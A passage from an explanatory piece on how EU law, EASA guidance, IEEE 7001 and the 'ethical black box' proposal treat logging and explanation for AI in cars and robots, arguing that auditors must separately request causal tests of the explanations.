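The EU AI Act requires more, but its requirements don't apply directly to cars. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. When certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not to a car's braking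 decisions.

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Even those dates matter little for cars and aircraft, because Article 2 exempts AI covered by the EU's existing vehicle and aviation laws from most of the Act, including the articles on logging and explanation. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Vehicle law could therefore eventually require logging in cars.

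The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning (second issue, 2024) separates the explanations that pilots and other users need during operation from those that engineers and investigators need before or afterwards. For engineers and investigators, the agency asks applicants to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight. The paper is guidance, not law, and applicants choose and justify their own methods of explanation.

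IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard published in 2021, sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users and accident investigators. At one of the higher levels for users, a system must be able to answer "What would you do if...?" questions, which resemble the question about the Cruise car's classification. But the answer could be a rationalisation produced by a separate model.

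In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously store its sensor data and relevant internal states. The aim is to let investigators find out why a robot acted as it did, including when its decisions had ethical consequences. Triples would suit such a recorder because they can hold the robot's decisions and stated reasons beside the sensor data. But a recorder stores whatever the robot's software gives it, including errors such as the "side collision" label in the San Francisco accident.

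None of these texts appears to require that explanations be causally tested. A manufacturer can meet the recording rules without giving reasons, and can meet the requests for reasons without rerunning the system with the cited factor changed. An auditor who wants such a test must request it separately, for example as part of the safety case. The request should name the decisions to test, require necessity and sufficiency rates for each type of scene, and specify that someone other than the manufacturer chooses the scenes.
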